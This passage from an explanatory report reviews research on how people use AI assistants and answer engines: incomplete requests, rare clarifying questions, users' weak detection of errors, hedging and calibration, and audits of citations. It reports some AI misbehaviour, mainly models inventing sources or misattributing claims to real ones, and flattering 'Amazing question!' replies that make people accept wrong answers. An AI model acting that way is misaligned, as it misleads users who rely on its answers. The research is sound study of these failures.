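| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower on average in the conversations than when the models were given the full scenario, partly because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 of the opening messages gave only partial information. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16 conversations. Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the reply. The models also misinterpreted what users told them. In two conversations the model focused on one incidental term, once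 "Saudi Arabia", and expanded on that. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Information was also lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, but fewer than 34.5 per cent of the final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

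The participants read about symptoms rather than feeling them, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether the public would benefit. They also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than the real people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios. Developers who test only with simulated users could therefore miss the problem.

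### How often language models ask

Doctors fill gaps in a patient's story by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final one in 66 cases. Language models more often answer straight away and leave the user to correct them.

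Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared GPT-3.5 with people in three settings: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for donations. They gave the model part of a real conversation and had it write the next turn in place of the supporter, teacher or fundraiser. They then counted *grounding acts*, which are attempts to clarify what the other person meant, follow-up questions and acknowledgements of understanding. Across several models, generated turns were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than human turns to contain a grounding act. Human teachers asked for clarification in 3.8 per cent of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 0.6 per cent. In emotional support, people did so in 3.1 per cent of turns and GPT-3.5 never did.

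Shaikh and colleagues concluded that training on people's ratings is partly to blame, but the evidence on questions is fairly thin. In emotional support, follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 per cent of turns between two versions of the model Mistral, but the margins of error overlapped. Requests for clarification stayed below 1 per cent in both versions.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that, in logs of real use, chatbots asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, while users clarified the chatbots' output in 6 per cent. The paper therefore states that models clarify a third as often as people. But in another set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2 per cent of turns, so asking rarely is not a fault in itself. It is more worrying that users had to correct a misunderstanding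 in 18 per cent of their turns with chatbots, compared with 3 per cent with the human assistants, although the tasks differed too. Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In one set of logs, a user's opening message had a 12 per cent chance of signalling one, and the chance rose to 30 per cent for the message after it.

The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from about 1,700 real requests, some clear and some very vague, such as "I need to remove a heart". Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 answered the clear requests without asking a question 96 per cent of the time, but asked an appropriate clarifying or follow-up question in only 2 per cent of the cases that called for one. Their average score was 23 per cent, roughly what a model would get by never asking anything, since about a quarter of the requests needed no question. The researchers selected requests that were likely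 to cause trouble, so the 2 per cent figure doesn't describe everyday use.

More recent models differ widely in how often they ask questions. On long tasks with missing information, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) records at least one question in 52 per cent of GPT-5.2's sessions, 23 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and none of Gemini 3 Flash's. Claude did better than GPT-5.2 although it asked less, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to their questions. In *LHAW* (2026), an automated judge found unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the GPT-5.2 trials that contained any questions, while the Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent of theirs. The most common fault was packing several questions into one.

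On the programming tasks in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), almost every model asked fewer questions than the task required. Letting a model reason at length before replying improved its code but didn't reliably make it ask more. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) indicates that models handle a clearly missing detail much better than an intention the user never stated. For the piano driver, a model would be more likely to ask which town the school is in than to realise that someone moving a piano probably isn't in an ordinary car.

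Telling a model to ask questions before giving advice can help up to a point. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues sent messages from four invented patients to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One patient begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and reveals only later that he takes insulin for diabetes and has skipped a dose, which could make this an emergency. Nine of the 12 first replies gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers told the models to ask first, none of the first replies gave such advice. But only one model asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication, the question that mattered most, and none had asked about either without the instruction. With four cases, each run once per model, these counts are only an illustration. They do suggest that the danger lies in complaints that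 sound less serious, which mostly drew advice when the models had no instruction to ask, while a patient who opened with "chest hurt" drew warnings and questions from all three.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also found instructions inadequate, because models then asked about every request or asked too vaguely to learn anything. They trained a small model instead, scoring each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer:

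gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

In a made-up example, a reply that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores log 4, or about 1.39, and a reply that leaves it at 0.2 scores zero. A separate reward or penalty depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so the model also learns when not to ask for clarification. This method beat the strongest existing one on three sets of test questions, even though the existing one used a larger model.

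### Guess, state the guess, offer a choice or ask

When a request has several plausible readings, a tool can guess without saying so, which is quickest but leaves the user to find any error in the answer itself. It can also guess and state its reading, for example "St Mary's Primary School, Westbridge, by car", so the user only has to read one line to check it. It can offer alternatives, such as three schools with their towns. The user then has to recognise the right one rather than describe it, but they may pick the nearest match if the right one isn't on the list. Or the tool can ask a clarifying question and wait, which suits requests with too many readings to list but requires the user to know the answer to the question.

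A simple rule helps to choose between guessing and asking. Asking pays when

p × u × L > k

where p is the chance that the guess is wrong, u the chance that the user doesn't notice, L the loss if she doesn't, and k the cost of the question. A tool that guesses makes an unnoticed error with probability p × u, so its average loss is p × u × L, while a question costs k every time. The rule assumes that the user's reply settles the matter and that correcting an error she has noticed costs nothing. If each correction costs c, the left side grows by p × (1 − u) × c.

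Suppose a navigation system picks the wrong St Mary's one time in ten, three drivers in ten overlook the town's name, the detour takes 90 minutes (5,400 seconds), and answering a question takes ten seconds. Guessing then wastes 0.1 × 0.3 × 5,400 = 162 seconds on average, so the system should ask which St Mary's the driver means. If the designers print the town in large letters beside the pin, and only one driver in a hundred still overlooks it, the average loss falls to 0.1 × 0.01 × 5,400 = 5.4 seconds. That is less time than the question takes, so the system no longer needs to ask. For a diabetic who has skipped his insulin, a misreading could do so much harm that the system should ask even if the harmless reading is nearly always right.

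Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who co-wrote *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used this kind of reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), where he weighed the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. In practice, someone has to estimate these quantities, and p is hard to estimate. Shaikh and colleagues trained a program to predict from a request alone whether the user would run into trouble. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using even this weak predictor to decide when a small model should ask raised the model's score on RIFTS to 54 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because similar predictors had selected the test requests.

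Designers may also set u too low if they assume that users examine every answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point to research showing that people in cooperative conversation seldom judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. They add that users of such systems are usually trying to finish a task, not to assess the system. These users may well overlook a line that states how the tool interpreted their request.

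How much users mind clarifying questions depends on what they came for. Someone who welcomes questions about a health problem might resent four about a restaurant's opening hours. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four Google studies with 163 people, in which people with health questions valued being asked for details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In the largest study, 130 people tried both an ordinary Gemini model and a version trained to seek context, and rated the second more helpful and more relevant. The second version showed its best answer so far in one column and its questions in another, so people could see something useful before they finished the questions. However, these were ratings of the conversation, and people can like a conversation that ends in a wrong answer.

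### Repeating the request in plain words

A restatement of the request is useful only if it describes the interpretation the tool acted on. In the chat logs, Shaikh and colleagues found that models produced too many acknowledgements, such as "I understand" or a repetition of part of the instruction, while users were still correcting the models. Repeating the user's words reassures her but gives her no interpretation to compare with what she meant.

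*"What It Wants Me To Say"* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a spreadsheet assistant that showed users how it had interpreted their requests. It turned a request into program code, ran the code, and translated the code back into plain, consistently worded English. If a shopkeeper asked for average daily sales and the code counted the days he was closed as zero, an accurate translation would include that step, but a paraphrase of his request would hide it. In a study with 24 people, those who saw the translations came to understand what the assistant could do and how to word a request better than those who got general guidance on phrasing. The study is stronger evidence that translations improve understanding than that they help people catch errors. An assistant that answers in prose has no code to translate, so its restatement of the request may not match its answer.

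For advice on symptoms, the tool can repeat the facts it has collected. The instruction that Hua and colleagues wrote also told the models to end with a short summary for the patient to read to a clinician. Ten of the 12 conversations with the instruction contained a structured summary, compared with none of those without it. This count does not measure the quality of the summaries. Under the researchers' scoring scheme, a good summary also lists what is still unknown. A line such as "long-term illnesses: not discussed" might have prompted the vomiting patient to mention his diabetes. A navigation system can likewise show its default settings by adding "for a car, leaving now" to the name of the school.

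## Judging an answer by how it looks

Once a tool has interpreted the request correctly, the user still has to decide whether the answer is right. Suppose a driver wants to go from A to D on a map with four roads. A–B and B–D take 10 minutes each, A–C takes 8 and C–D takes 9. The tool proposes A–C–D, which takes 17 minutes.

A driver shown the route A–C–D can confirm at a glance that the two roads meet at C and that 8 and 9 minutes add up to 17. To confirm that the route is the fastest, she must compare it with every alternative. Here the only alternative is A–B–D, which takes 20 minutes, but a journey with ten successive choices between two roads has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes. If a road crew closed C–D this morning and the tool has no record of it, she should take A–B–D, but the screen looks the same as it did yesterday.

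An error in an answer is visible if the reader can find it by comparing parts of the answer with each other or with what she already knows. A reply that a bridge opened in 1931 and closed for repairs in 1928 contains a visible error. If the reply only gives 1931 for a bridge that opened in 1913, most readers will miss the error, which is then silent. The same error can be visible to one reader and silent to another. For example, a member of the road crew would reject the route A–C–D at once. Claims that something is the fastest, cheapest or best are especially hard to judge from the answer alone because they depend on options the answer leaves out.

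### What readers go by

People who judge an answer without checking anything else can catch real errors by asking whether it fits what they know and whether its parts agree. They also judge it by how smoothly it reads, how long it is, how friendly and certain it sounds, and whether it gives reasons. These cues are somewhat useful when a person is answering, because someone who doesn't know a subject tends to hesitate or run out of things to say. They are much less useful with a language model, which can write a fluent, detailed paragraph supporting a false claim as easily as a true one.

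Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users online, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about how they deal with false answers. Thirty-eight per cent said they always verify a language model's answers, 51 per cent that they do so selectively, and 11 per cent that they never do. The 38 per cent figure is probably too high, because some people who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees relied on such output without checking it.

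How the selective group chooses what to check matters as much as the group's size. One participant wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This rule catches only errors that make an answer seem wrong or unclear. A quarter of the participants said they decide based on the consequences a mistake would have for them. This is a better rule, since those consequences don't depend on how convincing the answer looks.

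In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to log which pages people opened, instead of asking them. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three wrongly. They made checking easier than usual by putting a search button beside the chatbot, and they paid participants a small amount for accuracy. Even so, 63 people opened no ordinary web page for any question, while 82 opened at least one for every question. People were about equally likely to check whether the chatbot was right or wrong. They checked more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but most of the variation came from differences between individuals.

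The experiment also showed that people can be misled when an answer fits what they already know. People who felt more familiar with a topic did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. When it was wrong, their odds of answering correctly were about a third lower for each standard deviation increase in familiarity. Participants rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's answer, so a plausible answer may have made the topic feel familiar.

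To test tone, Yazan and colleagues had a second chatbot rewrite the same answers with emojis and an opening "Amazing question!". The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version, after adjustment for factors such as trust in chatbots. Their accuracy didn't fall measurably, perhaps because many who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer then chose another wrong option.

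### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can use these probabilities to see how strongly the model favours B over the other options, but the user normally sees only the sentence "The answer is B" and an explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information users miss by seeing only the text. In its experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

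The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities in two ways. The first was *calibration*, or how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. To measure it, they sorted answers into bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. For example, a reader might be 90 per cent confident about 60 answers, of which 60 per cent are right, and 50 per cent confident about another 40, of which 45 per cent are right. Her calibration error would be 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

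Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a reader can find the errors. If 60 per cent of a tool's answers are right and she gives each one a 60 per cent chance of being right, her calibration is perfect, but she can't tell which to reject. The second measure, *discrimination*, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

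The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that people didn't get from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were much more accurate than they were. This was partly because the researchers had included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50 to 63 per cent right, and participants had no way of knowing that the test was harder than everyday use. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people couldn't tell the better answers from the worse.

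In a second set of experiments, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each participant read a bare statement of about nine words for some questions, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and a short or long explanation for others. The long explanations typically ran to between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. People scored 0.54 at telling right from wrong with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to see.

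### Whether reasons help people find errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a way to measure this directly. They call a justification *error-verifiable* if it helps a reader judge correctly whether the answer is right. Their metric, balanced verifiability, takes five steps:

1. A rater sees a question and the model's answer, and judges whether the answer is right.
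2. A rater sees the same question and answer with the model's justification, and judges again.
3. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was correct.
4. In each group, they work out the share of second judgements that were correct.
5. They average the four shares, giving each group equal weight.

The table shows how this works for 100 answers, with invented counts.

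| Answer | First judgement | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Right | Accepted | 78 | 78 | 1.00 |

The rater judged 82 answers correctly without the justifications and 91 with them. Nearly all of the gain came from right answers she had previously doubted. She still accepted 7 of the 12 wrong answers, down from 8. The metric is (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.70, which reflects the weakness in the first row better than 91 per cent does.

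A rater who accepts everything scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, however accurate the model is. A rater who ignores the justifications and repeats her first judgements also scores 0.5, because she gets everything wrong in two groups and everything right in the other two. But because the four groups have equal weight, one changed verdict among the four wrong answers in the table that she first rejected would move the score by more than six points, while one among the 78 would barely change it.

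Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on 40 problems from mathematics competitions. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight without. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time without justifications and 80.9 per cent with them. The difference is about four of the 152 judgements in each condition, which is too few to show that justifications do harm, but there was no sign that they helped. These students could do much of the mathematics themselves. Language models acting as quick raters were right 55 per cent of the time without a justification and 85 per cent with one. People who can't judge an answer unaided might gain in the same way, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test such people.

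Collecting human judgements is slow, so the researchers used models as raters for everything else, after finding that the models' ratings agreed moderately well with the students'. They found that making a model more accurate didn't make its errors easier to detect. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have among the lowest verifiability scores, and they lost points mostly on wrong answers.

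The training of one small model, Tulu 3.1, gives a possible reason. Raters who had first accepted a wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem then read the justification for it. They corrected themselves 72 per cent of the time after the model had been trained on examples of good answers, but 60 per cent of the time after the next stage, which trained it to produce the kind of reply people prefer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this later stage made all the justifications more fluent and so removed the roughness that had helped raters recognise the wrong ones.

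### Answers that admit doubt

When readers can't tell how uncertain an answer is, the assistant could state it, but assistants seldom do so unprompted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how language models communicate risk, reviews earlier studies in which models rarely hedged and reported an average confidence of 94 per cent in their explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality. In another of those studies, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a person may most need to know how certain the answer is.

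Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose at each step. To simulate an assistant that expresses its real degree of doubt, the researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, readers' confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

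However, participants' own answers didn't improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's option 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. They lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, so the wording could make them more suspicious without helping them correct more errors. The experiments didn't allow them to look the answer up or ask someone, as a suspicious reader could elsewhere.

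Later experiments give less reason to think that models can hedge the right answers. Zhu and colleagues ranked each model's answers by its confidence and rewrote the least confident share to sound unsure, varying that share from none to all. If the models had been less confident in their wrong answers, hedging only some answers should have given the best results. In most cases it was best to hedge all or none of them, and the gain was usually below 0.02 on the verifiability metric. The results may differ from those of Steyvers and colleagues because the latter's questions covered the whole range of model confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also had people read the hedged answers, while Zhu and colleagues used models.

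In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied the effect of a hedge separately from the question of where to put it. In their puzzle task, a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. An instruction such as "the pink piece" may fit two of them. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of the task and asked whether they thought the AI had chosen the intended piece.

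People who saw only the AI's usual message, which often just repeated the instruction, accepted 78 per cent of the wrong placements. Their discrimination score was 0.50, the same as guessing. Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and also expressed doubt when the placement was wrong. They accepted 36 per cent of the wrong placements but 74 per cent of the right ones.

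The result for the second group is a best case, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong and put the hedges there. For another group, they placed the hedges according to the model's uncertainty, which was higher for a wrong placement than for a right one only about 55% of the time. These hedges made people more hesitant without improving their decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that they can do more harm than good.

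The researchers also found that the models' reported uncertainty did not always rise with their errors. When instructions became vaguer, errors rose from none to 77 per cent and reported uncertainty rose too. When the researchers added similar-looking pieces, errors rose from 19 to 50 per cent but reported uncertainty barely changed. An assistant with the same weakness might express doubt about "the school in the next town" but not about "St Mary's Primary School", even though several schools have that name.

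Showing a confidence score beside the answer raises similar problems. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better, because the cases that were hard for the machine were also hard for them. In another experiment, the accuracy people had observed influenced them more than the system's stated confidence. A score may therefore have little effect on a user who has already seen the tool be right many times.

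### Marking doubtful parts and showing a step to check

A hedge at the top of an answer doesn't show which sentence might be wrong. Zhu and colleagues tried marking individual claims instead. A program split each justification into factual claims, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) labeled each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the program added notes beside the relevant claims. On factual questions, the notes raised the verifiability score for all three models tested by 0.026 to 0.086.

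The raters were again language models, so it is still unclear whether people would read the notes and use them properly. Marking may also be unnecessary when a developer has a stronger model, since that model could answer the question itself. Marking is more useful when the checker can tell that a claim lacks support but can't supply the right one, as when a road report is three days old.

Zhu and colleagues used a program to compare each mathematics answer with several others the same model had written to the same problem, and to rewrite the justification to point out where the answers disagreed. Scores rose for every model, by between 0.024 and 0.083. The method gave no consistent gain on factual questions, probably because disagreement between answers can reveal a calculation error but can't establish a date. When the researchers changed only the style of the justifications, scores for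 school arithmetic fell for every model, although earlier studies had suggested that simpler or better organised explanations help people. The methods that worked added information missing from the original justification.

The four roads show what such information could look like. "This route avoids slower roads" gives the driver nothing to test. "17 minutes, against 20 by way of B" gives her a comparison she can make. Listing alternatives becomes useless on a map with a thousand routes, but even there the software can provide a shorter proof. It prints beside each junction the least time needed to reach it from A, which is 0 at A, 10 at B, 8 at C and 17 at D. A checker then takes each road in turn and confirms that the numbers at its two ends differ by no more than the road's driving time:

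- A–B: 10 − 0 = 10, and the road takes 10
- B–D: 17 − 10 = 7, and the road takes 10
- A–C: 8 − 0 = 8, and the road takes 8
- C–D: 17 − 8 = 9, and the road takes 9

If this holds for every road, a driver's number can never rise by more than the minutes driven, so no route from A to D can take less than 17 minutes. For the journey with ten choices, the check takes 20 comparisons, one for each road, instead of 1,024. Few drivers would do this by hand, but a second program could do it without relying on the first program's search.

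The proof fails if C–D is closed, because it assumes the map's roads and times are correct. The display can guard against this error only by showing what the answer depends on, for example "assumes C–D is open; closures last updated on Monday", which gives the driver one specific fact to look up.

### What developers ask of their assistants

Two large developers have published rules on how their assistants should handle doubt. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which describes intended behaviour and changes several times a year. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, includes the headings "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty". In the October version, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".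 It also listed "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to limit the damage from mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should treat false or unsupported premises and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, both headings were guidelines, the weakest kind of rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a conversation's context can shift guidelines on things like tone, but that only an explicit instruction can override the rules on truthfulness. So if a user's messages suggest that she wants short, firm replies, the assistant might say less about its uncertainty, even though she never asked it to.

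Anthropic's equivalent for its assistant Claude is *Claude's constitution*, which Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith largely wrote. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary on it, lists "Calibrated" among the honesty properties Anthropic wants Claude to have. Hugobowne's summary, *Claude's Constitution*, notes that the constitution also treats too much caution as a real risk. Hedging every answer would therefore be a poor way to comply, even though it did about as well as selective hedging in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

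OpenAI and Anthropic both test whether their models follow the companies' written rules. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible with a few examples each, and published a chart of compliance by section. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, a small part of which comes from judging older models by newer rules, and acknowledges that its models don't yet follow the Model Spec fully. Anthropic's evaluation, Constitutional Adherence, includes honesty. Both companies are testing their own models, and the tests measure whether a reply follows a rule. An assistant could pass by saying "I'm not certain" in suitable places while its users kept accepting the same wrong answers.

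The puzzle experiment provides outside evidence on one of the rules, although it wasn't designed to test compliance. The instructions were often ambiguous, and GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5 per cent of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7 per cent. The models placed a piece without asking on most of the turns where their reported uncertainty was highest.

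## Checking an answer against its sources

Most answer engines print links beside their answers, so a user can compare an answer with something outside it. Suppose one tells the piano driver that the railway bridge on Mill Lane has a clearance of 3.4 metres, enough for her 3.2-metre van. She can check this in five steps:

1. Pick the claim that matters. Here it is the figure of 3.4 metres, not the year the bridge opened.
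2. Open the page that the answer cites for that claim.
3. Find the passage, for example by searching the page for "3.4" or "height".
4. Ask whether the passage supports the claim as worded. It may describe another Mill Lane, or the clearance before workers resurfaced the road.
5. Look for an independent source, such as the railway company's list of low bridges. Two news sites that copied the same press release count as one source.

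She has to pick one claim to check because a single answer contains so many. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found an average of about 13 factual claims and a median of eight cited pages per overview.

The wording matters because a page can mention everything in a claim and still contradict it. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. According to the cited pages, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A reader who skimmed them for "Artemis II" and "Moon" would have found both terms and could have missed the contradiction.

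### When a check is worth its cost

Most answers are right and checking takes time, so it makes no sense to check everything. A check pays when

e × d × L > k

where e is the chance that the claim is wrong, d the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on a wrong claim, and k the cost of checking.

Suppose that 5 in every 100 claims like the one about the bridge are wrong, and that in three of those five cases the cited page doesn't support the claim, while in the other two it contains the same mistake. A driver who opens the page will then catch three of the five errors, so d is 0.6. If hitting the bridge would cost her £2,000, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 2,000 = £60 to her on average. Two minutes of her time, at £20 an hour, cost 67 pence. For a café's closing time, where a mistake might cost her £5, the same check is worth 15 pence, so she should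 skip it. With these figures, a two-minute check is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about £22.

She can use the same rule to decide whether to check an independent source as well. Two of the 97 claims that pass the first check, about 2 per cent, are still wrong. If five more minutes of checking would find 90 per cent of the remaining errors, the extra check is worth about £37 and costs £1.67, so she should continue. This calculation assumes that checking never makes her reject a correct claim. An experiment described below shows that this assumption is too optimistic.

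### References to sources that do not exist

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, does not support the claim, or supports the claim but is wrong. Sadeddine and colleagues note that language models have made up sources and attributed made-up statements to real ones.

Answer engines that retrieve pages before writing seem to invent few links. Xu and colleagues got text from more than 99 per cent of the cited pages they tried to collect, although they left out social media. The risk is greater when an assistant writes references without retrieving anything, especially if somebody then pastes them into a document without clickable links.

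Professional readers can miss such references. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, a trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two court decisions that did not exist. The wife appealed and pointed out the problem, and the Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal judges suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI. Searching a legal database for either decision would have shown that it did not exist, but an invented case name and number in the usual format look just like real ones.

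Academic reviewers have made the same mistake. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks, and it nearly always settles whether the source exists, but each reader may assume that someone else has done it.

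### Pages that do not support the claim

The most widely quoted figure on faulty answers comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions of its own, and whether it gave enough context. They found a significant problem on at least one of these criteria in 45 per cent of the answers.

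The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20 per cent of answers, significant sourcing problems in 31 per cent and a significant lack of context in 14 per cent, and one answer could have several problems. The 45 per cent figure is therefore not the share of answers that were false, but press reports often blur the difference. Advanced Television (2025) ran the headline "AI misrepresents news content 45% of the time", and Tsimitakis (2025), in *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds*, wrote that 45 per cent of answers contained accuracy issues.

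The sourcing figure includes answers whose sources didn't support them, but also answers that gave no sources and answers that made incorrect or unverifiable claims about their sources. Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with about 18 per cent for the other three assistants together. The broadcasters had also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, an instruction ordinary users rarely give.

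When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*. A reader who opened the link could have found that the video contained none of the information. A reader who tracked down the programme would have learned that it was satirical, and so no basis for a factual answer either.

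Users can also draw on the EBU's results to help estimate e, the chance of an error. When asked how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, the assistants gave answers with a significant problem other than sourcing 47 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. They did worst on stories that were still changing, so it is more useful to check a death toll from last week than a settled fact.

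Other researchers have counted individual claims or sentences instead of whole answers. In 2023 Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences written by four early answer engines. Three audits in 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews.

Xu and colleagues submitted trending searches to Google between 13 March and 21 April and compared 98,020 claims in the resulting AI overviews with the pages they cited. They used a language model to do the comparison, and its verdicts matched those of human checkers on 98 of 100 test cases. The cited pages failed to support 11.0 per cent of the claims, an average of about 1.4 per overview. The pages didn't mention 7.0 per cent of the claims, contradicted 2.7 per cent and conflicted with one another on 1.4 per cent.

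Oumi, a startup that makes software for detecting unsupported claims, audited Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of 1,609 overviews gave the right answer and had support for every claim. Another 52 per cent gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim, and 9 per cent gave a wrong answer. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for.

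Oumi also compared overviews from two versions of Google's model on the same 158 questions. The newer version's answers were more reliable but harder to confirm from their links. Wrong answers fell from 11 to 6 per cent of the total, while right answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 per cent of the total. The *Times* article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, mistakenly gives 37 and 56 per cent as shares of the right answers. The correct shares would be about 42 and 60 per cent.

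In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected overviews for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026. After correcting for errors in their checking software, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7 per cent of the cited statements, with a plausible range of 45 to 69 per cent. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

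| Audit | Questions | Unit counted | Share without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Difficult factual questions, February 2026 | Claims | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, March–April 2026 | Claims | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | Cited statements | About 43% |

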